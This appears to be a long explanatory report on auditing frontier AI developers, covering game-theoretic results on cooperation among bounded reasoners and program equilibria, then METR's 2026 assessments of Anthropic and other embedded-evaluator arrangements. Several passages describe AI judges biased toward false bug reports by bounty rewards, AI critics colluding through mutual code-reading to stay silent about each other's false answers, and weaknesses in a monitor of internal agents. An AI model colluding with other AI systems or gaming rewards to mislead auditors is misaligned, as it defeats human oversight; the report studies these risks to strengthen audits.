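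Large rewards for finding faults can also produce false accusations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two AI models to judge whether computer programs were correct. A model received a sure reward for calling a program correct, and a different reward for reporting a bug with an example that proved it. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times the sure reward, one model recognised only 45 percent of the correct programs as correct, and the other only 52 percent. An AI auditor trained on bounties could develop the same bias.

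Finally, the honesty condition assumes that the developer knows whether its claim is true. Suppose instead that the developer thinks the claim has a probability u of being false, and that it pays the penalty for any false claim the auditor catches. Making the claim then has an expected value of b − pdu(b + F). In the first example, this is positive whenever u is below 20 percent, even if the auditor checks every claim. So a developer that sees a 15 percent chance that its model is dangerous would still do better by calling it safe. If the penalty applied only to deliberate lies, the developer would also have a reason to avoid tests that might prove its claim false.

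## Can parties with limited reasoning power cooperate by inspecting each other?

Penalties work only if someone has the power to impose them. Game theorists have also studied whether two self-interested parties can cooperate without an enforcer, either because they deal with each other many times or because each can see how the other makes decisions. The answer depends partly on how much reasoning the parties can do, and limits on their reasoning sometimes lead to better outcomes for both.

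### Why unlimited reasoners defect

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one player's payoffs, using the numbers from *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014).

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| Defect | 5 | −3 |

Defecting earns two points more whatever the other player does. So both defect and get −3, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

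Playing ten times doesn't help if both players know the number of rounds in advance. In the tenth round, they have no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with −30 points instead of 30.

This argument assumes that the players can use any strategy, but a real player can carry out only some of them. According to Halpern (2007), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a game of n rounds has 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies, which is about two billion for five rounds and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

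### Machines too small to count

One way to model a limited player is as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. The tit-for-tat strategy, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, requires two states.

Against tit for tat, the best plan for ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from always cooperating. But a machine needs ten states to do this. As long as both players cooperate, it receives the same input every round, so once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same cooperative moves forever. A machine with nine states or fewer that ever defects must therefore first do so by the ninth round, while tit for tat can still retaliate. Such a machine does best by defecting in the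 last two rounds, which earns 8 × 3 + 5 − 3 = 26 points.

So if both machines have between two and nine states, neither player can gain by abandoning tit for tat, and both earn the full 30 points. For N rounds, the general condition is that each machine has at least two states and fewer than N (Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). Constant defection by both players is also still an equilibrium, so limiting the number of states makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

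In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. For k = 3 and T = 1,000, the range is 10 to a billion states, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 rounds is enough. The players require each other to make a complicated series of moves, which uses up memory and leaves too few states for counting the rounds.

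Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) found that limiting one of the players is enough for cooperation. Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a more general version in which the smaller machine's number of states must grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, and the other machine can be any size. If both machines have exponentially many states, the players again defect in every round.

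A larger machine also gains little in a direct contest. Suppose one player wins if the two choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. A player whose machine has n states can draw a random series of n choices and repeat it. Ben-Porath proved, in a theorem Neyman also presents, that an opponent can't exploit the repetition in the long run unless its machine is exponentially larger. For n = 100, a machine with slightly more than 2ⁿ states would have over 10³⁰ of them. These results describe the limit as n grows, so they give only a rough idea for any particular n.

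#### When unused threats cost money

Cooperation is harder to sustain when players prefer simpler strategies. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied an endlessly repeated game in which players choose machines to play for them. Players want the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, prefer the one with the fewest states. Without that preference, lasting cooperation would be easy to sustain.

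Suppose both players use tit for tat. They always cooperate, so neither ever uses the state for defecting, and each gains by removing it to simplify its machine. But a player without that state can't retaliate, so the other can defect without being punished. Rubinstein proves that mutual cooperation can't last forever if players may replace their machines at any stage. The stable outcomes are constant defection and cycles that include rounds where the players take turns exploiting each other. He compares the lost threats to social institutions that decay when nobody uses them.

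Whether players can cooperate depends on how the model treats complexity. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that cooperation becomes possible again if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can choose their machines at random. But *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) cites work by Banks and Sundaram, who also counted the complexity of the transitions between states and found that constant defection is the only equilibrium.

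### Programs that read each other

Players who can read each other's strategies may not need repeated rounds to cooperate. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3 points from a single round. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most −3.

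Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by submitting a different program. He proves that the same method works for other games and any number of players. It can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The weakness is that each program cooperates only with an identical copy of itself. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave the same way. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls these equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text.

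*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two copies play each other, each simulation starts another inside it until one cooperates outright, which takes 100 levels on average. Every level above then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it defects 99 percent of the time.

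### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches every proof of up to k characters and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects.

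Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, as long as k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about the first. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

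The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement C is provable, then C is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove C itself. In symbols, where ⊢ means "the system proves" and □ means "there is a proof that",

if ⊢ (□C → C), then ⊢ C.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016) proved a version with limits, later published in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₘ mean "there is a proof of at most m characters that". The limit m = f(k) must be a computable function that increases faster than the logarithm of k. Then

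if ⊢ (∀k > k₁)(□ₘ p(k) → p(k)), there is a k₂ such that ⊢ (∀k > k₂) p(k).

Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some threshold, the statement is true if it has a short enough proof. Then the system can prove that the statement is true for every k above some possibly higher threshold.

For DUPOC, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate, and f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. This follows from the program's code, so the condition holds and the theorem applies.

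#### Why a long enough limit is enough

The proof avoids an endless chain of "I know that you know" by using a sentence that refers to itself. Call it Ψ: "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate." The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the programs can verify Ψ.
2. They can then also verify that they have done so, and Ψ tells them that they will cooperate. They now have a proof of cooperation.
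3. DUPOC cooperates when it finds such a proof, so both programs cooperate. This shows that if they can verify Ψ, they will cooperate, which is exactly what Ψ says. So Ψ is true.
4. The first three steps are themselves a proof of Ψ, so the programs can verify it, and they cooperate.

All of this has to fit within k characters. The theorem supplies one general proof for every k above k₂, and each program then has to substitute its own k. The number of digits in k grows only logarithmically, so raising the limit from a billion characters to a trillion adds three digits wherever k appears but gives the program a thousand times as much room. Once k is large enough, the proof always fits. For smaller k, the search can fail, and both programs then defect even though each would have cooperated if it had found a proof.

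#### Surprises

CUPOD, a counterpart to DUPOC that looks more generous, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same theorem implies that two copies of CUPOD defect if k is large, because the prediction of defection is also self-fulfilling.

Critch and colleagues work out several other pairings, all for large k.

| First program | Second program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
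| DUPOC | DUPOC | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | CUPOD | Both defect |
| Cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, so will you" | The same program, or DUPOC | Both cooperate |
| Defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you will defect" | The same program, or CUPOD | Both defect |
| DUPOC | CUPOD | Unproved; the researchers expect DUPOC to defect and CUPOD to cooperate |

Unlike the program that looks for an exact copy of itself, DUPOC can cooperate with programs written differently, even in another language. It cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates when it can easily verify that its opponent will. It does not cooperate with a program whose code is too complicated to analyse within k characters, even if that program is designed to cooperate.

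The programs also don't have to cooperate with certainty. If a program cooperates with probability q when it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q, then two copies of it both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80 percent when q is 90 percent.

As written, the search is too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. But if each program tries the right proof first, both finish almost immediately. In 2022 the researchers listed building a version that runs on an ordinary computer as an open problem, and they expected that someone could do it.

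### When thinking has a cost

Halpern and Pass include the cost of computation in the payoffs. Suppose you win $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer, and get $1 for not answering. In standard game theory, you should always work out the answer. But if the number is large enough, the computation costs more than the extra dollar, and most people would take the $1.

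In this model, each player chooses a program, and the payoff depends on both the program's output and the computation it uses. Some games then have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, when computation doesn't affect payoffs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly at random. Now suppose a random choice takes slightly more computation than a fixed one, which slightly lowers the payoff. Against any given opponent, some fixed choice does at least as well as a random one and uses less computation, so neither player will randomise. But fixed choices aren't an equilibrium either, because if one player always chooses rock, the other will choose paper, the first will switch to scissors, and so on.

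The problem can arise even if tossing coins is free. A program that makes at most t tosses can produce only probabilities of the form m/2ᵗ, and none of these equals one-third. The program can come very close to one-third, so the players can still reach an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than a tiny amount by switching programs. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if all computation is free and the game is finite and computable.

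A small penalty for using memory can also support cooperation. Suppose two players in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma value each round at 90 percent of the one before. They see each other's last move without penalty but lose points for any further memory. A player who wants to defect only in the last round has to keep count. Defecting then gains two points, which are worth only 2 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.01, at the start of the game, so a memory penalty of 0.011 is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium. If only one player faces the penalty, that player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates for 49 rounds and defects in the last.

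### What carries over to an audit

None of these theorems is about AI audits, so any lesson for a developer and an auditor is an inference. The most useful one is that if an auditor approves every model in which it finds no fault, it will approve more models when it has less budget to search. Similarly, when CUPOD is limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because a proof of the defection doesn't fit within that limit.

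DUPOC's rule protects a weak auditor better. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system is sound. This holds even if the parties aren't equally powerful and their programs aren't similar. An auditor could follow the same rule by withholding approval until the developer supplies a proof of its claim. But the auditor would then reject many honest developers, because such proofs are practical only for narrow claims, like the one about a sandbox.

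The theorems on mutual cooperation are harder to apply to auditing, because they require each party to predict the other from its code. A developer consists of a model, its software and staff who can change their minds. Even an auditor with all the weights couldn't derive from them how the model will behave in general. The auditor would also need to know that the program it read is the one in use, which the theorems assume.

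Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a prediction that both will cooperate. If each already has a policy of cooperating once it is confident the other will, signing the prediction could lead both to cooperate without a contract. The researchers also warn that two institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other might stop cooperating once they do. Both ideas are analogies to the theorems, and nobody has proved them for people.

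The results on repeated games seem even further from an audit. They require many rounds, whereas a developer may release only a few major models a year. The players also see each other's true moves after every round, but an auditor often can't tell whether a claim was false. The main objection in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which reviews the work on automata, is that any noise breaks the complicated patterns used to fill up a machine's memory. Noise also disrupts tit for tat. If one player mistakes one cooperative move for a defection, the two take turns retaliating, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 0 until another error ends the cycle. A false alarm in an audit could have the same effect.

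The parties' unequal resources could still matter at the end of a long relationship. In Halpern and Pass's example, the player who can use memory without penalty cooperates until the last round, then defects. A developer has a similar advantage if it knows which release will be decisive and the auditor doesn't. Years of honest reports would then be weak evidence about that release.

Random checks could also break down if choosing at random takes effort. At the equilibrium of the simple inspection game, the auditor gains equally from checking and from not checking, so even a little extra effort to randomise would tempt it to pick one and stick to it, and the developer could exploit the pattern. Software can randomise with almost no effort, but people do it badly. Halpern and Pass cite a study of professional tennis players, who switched the direction of their serves too often. Halpern and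 Pass also show that a pseudorandom generator, whose output only looks random, can use little computation and still be enough against an opponent that lacks the computing power to break it. An auditor should therefore let such a generator choose its checks, with a secret seed and enough security to withstand a developer with far more computing power.

Cooperation between AI systems can also undermine an audit. Canetti and colleagues suggested keeping two rival experts honest by rewarding each for exposing the other. If the experts are AI systems, this can create a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means staying silent about the other's false answers. Tennenholtz's theorem implies that programs able to read each other could sustain that silence in a single encounter, without exchanging messages. His equilibrium is fragile between independent programmers because it requires their programs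 to be exact copies, but two copies of the same model with the same instructions easily meet that requirement. An auditor that uses AI critics can reduce this risk by choosing models from different developers and preventing each from seeing the other's weights or instructions.

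## What have outside auditors confirmed at frontier developers?

In 2026, several leading developers let outside auditors work from internal records and talk to staff. The most detailed results came on November 5, when the nonprofit METR published two reports on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own AI research and development (AI R&D). If a developer's models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them, and before anyone outside the company knows.

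### What Anthropic claimed and what METR found

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

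Brinsa also describes a calculation that METR made from the private figures, which gave a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. This was not METR's overall estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because "less than two" would also be true of a speed-up of 1.2. Only someone who had seen both the public and private versions could have known that the public statement, though not false, was uninformative.

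METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models that existed on July 15 were low. But it also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The review appeared nearly four months after the July 15 date it covers.

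### How fast is "about twice as fast"?

In the second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main result, that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

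The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

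Access to unreleased models changed the assessment of Anthropic's pace. The internal models' scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9.

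#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

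These figures don't flatly contradict what Anthropic said in August, because Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the models' progress with their past progress. Suppose progress is now 2 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI multiplies the speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If progress is 3 times the old rate, the multiplier is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Both results are somewhat too low, because the calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old rate. So an auditor with eleven weeks inside the company still couldn't say whether AI had more or less than doubled its research speed.

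In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff gave a much higher average estimate for their own work, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the two numbers are consistent. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

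Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need a speed-up of 2² to 3², or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. The match with the polls is striking, but it rests on several rough assumptions, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

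### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's phrase "early warning threshold" probably refers to one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company sets out when it will tighten its safeguards. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
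- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

METR's guess of 80 percent seems enough for the second condition, which requires only a plausible attribution. It is less clear whether the first is met. METR measured progress against the average for March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest sustained rate was 20 percent higher than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, well short of a doubling. But the company only has to expect a doubling, so a forecast could be enough.

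Cotra personally thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. They mostly agree on the facts and differ mainly on how to apply a definition to an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, which is the usual difficulty with threshold claims.

### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, more than four times what the auditors had in the UK sandbagging game. METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 of the developer's employees, including researchers who could explain the numbers.

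The auditors learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. These dates are useful because a model can help with research inside a company long before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so its estimate depends on Anthropic having recorded and reported the models' scores correctly. A spot check of a few hundred benchmark answers would have tested whether it had.

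Anthropic had also planned to let METR check how the company divides its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders have almost no other way to verify a claim about how a company uses its computing power. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that nobody has verified the split.

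### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both reports, and it redacted the longer one heavily. METR states that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table below compares some of what METR published with what is missing.

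| Question | Published | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Estimates from the benchmark index, with their uncertainty | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the change is due to AI? | A subjective estimate of about 80 percent | METR's reasons for it, according to Cotra |
| Will it continue? | METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts |

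Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 and its wide range, but METR relied on that part of the argument least. It based its judgment of "about twice" partly on evidence that outside readers can't examine, and concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

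Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential details. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, conceded that withholding these details would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but argued that they had commercial value and could teach competitors to speed up their own research. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

The argument has some force, because a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous to publish for the same reason that the acceleration is worrying. But it is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from everyone, since a second auditor or a government body could read the full report under the same confidentiality and say whether it agreed. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but thinks Congress should ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

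### Reviews with narrower access

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how much an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. METR had the report and some additional non-public material.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its argument, which relied on a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that it had found in its own research that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

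METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated R&D is very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion, even with the changes that Anthropic planned to make.

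METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including the model's written reasoning. METR (2026) explains that it ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the narrowest of these reviews and the least redacted. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it altogether but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This was probably because they had seen much less that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The number of redactions is therefore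 a poor measure of a developer's openness, since a developer has nothing to redact if the auditor saw nothing confidential.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside the companies. Apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

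METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified the patches, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since moved to embedded evaluators. On October 15, two months into METR's assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November,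 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations, including Transluce, which ran the study of how models respond to a user's identity.

| | METR's review of the misalignment section | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 20, on earlier terms | Announced October 15 | Announced in mid-November |
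| Who | Three METR staff | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | One internal report | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Who decides on publication | Anthropic could veto it | METR | The assessors |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic could redact anything | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

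Neither arrangement is clearly better. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but it is a single organisation, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI has split the work among four groups with different skills, which makes shared blind spots less likely. But an agreed scope lets the developer keep an awkward question out of the audit, and a delay can make a finding useless if the model is released in the meantime.

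The definition of a "narrow" redaction will matter a great deal, because giving up the veto changes less than it seems to if Anthropic can still remove most of the informative evidence.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

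### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues offer a way to compare these audits. The levels rise as the auditor sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. The auditor gets some non-public information but relies heavily on what the developer chooses to provide.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more access and a wider view of the company, so that the findings depend less on the developer's own statements.
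- **Level 3** goes further in both respects, with more checking of the evidence itself.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer actively tries to deceive the auditor.

Nobody has published official grades for METR's audits, so assigning them levels takes some judgment. Jurkovic and colleagues had only one document to review, so their review is level 1 at best. The ten-day test of Mythos 5.1 also fits level 1. The acceleration assessment comes closer to level 2, because METR could compare internal data with interviews and make its own estimate. But Anthropic supplied the data, could decline requests and withdrew one check, so the assessment falls well short of level 3.

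Embedding an auditor for years could raise the level, because the auditor could watch decisions as they happen and notice when documents don't match what people say. Embedding doesn't by itself produce level 4, because even employees can be deceived, and many at a large company never see the records that would reveal a serious problem. To reach the top level, an auditor would need evidence that the developer can't fake, such as cryptographic commitments to the weights and proofs of which model ran.

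### How independent are the auditors?

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that there are many questions about both the science of evaluation and the independence of the field. Most of the doubts about independence concern money, access, personal ties and numbers.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR acknowledges similar help from several developers. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt its other work. Anthropic partly concedes the problem and would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*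 (Stanciuc, 2026). With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund so that no auditor depended on the company it was judging.

Unpaid auditors still depend on the developer for access. A frontier developer can send an auditor away or decline to renew the agreement, whereas the standard inspection game assumes the inspected party can't refuse inspection. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised the redactions anyway, which is some evidence of independence, but readers can't know what a more cautious auditor would have left out. A legal right of access would remove this pressure more reliably than trusting auditors to resist it.

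The people who can do this work also come from a small field, and developers want to hire them. One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. These are sensible remedies for one case, but they do less about the general problem that an auditor may have friends at the developer or hope to work there one day.

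#### Cultural capture

Auditors who spend months among a company's employees may start to share their assumptions without noticing. Bank examiners face the same risk, so Anthropic's comparison with them counts against embedding auditors as well as for it.

The November assessment offers evidence on both sides. METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's public statement and openly complained about the redactions. But McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the assessment. The internal evidence may be convincing, or eleven weeks of conversation with people who believe that AI is transforming their work may have influenced the team. Outsiders would normally read the evidence to decide between these explanations, but most of it is redacted.

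An auditor captured by the developer might either understate or overstate acceleration. A finding of rapid acceleration may alarm regulators, but it may also impress investors if the company is about to sell shares.

#### Too few people

Two and a half full-time staff could study one question about one company, but they could not also have reviewed its biological safeguards, security or training data. Six embedded evaluators can cover more, but Anthropic's August report alone makes eight main claims about misalignment. If the evaluators choose their own topics and don't announce them in advance, the company has to prepare for a check on any topic. If the company helps to choose, it can steer them away from its weakest points.

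Anthropic responds to the broader worry by saying that embedded evaluators make its responsibility for safety "more verifiable" without reducing it. This fairly describes METR's work so far. METR was the first to confirm that the risk from the July models looked low to a well-informed outsider and that a public statement could have been franker.

### What developers now have to do

The nearest deadlines come from voluntary commitments in the United States. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31,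 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These dates are in an odd order, because a company can meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor a month before anyone has set standards for the controls the auditor might check. The terms of access, the right to publish and the source of funding matter more than the date on the contract, as the differences between METR's reviews show.

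The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, but doesn't require them to hire outsiders to do it. Developers can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter while so few people can do the work. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and to appoint independent experts, which gives them a right of access that developers can't withdraw.

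California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they approach the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer could comply by reporting that it used none, though it would then have to explain that choice to customers and insurers while its competitors named their auditors.
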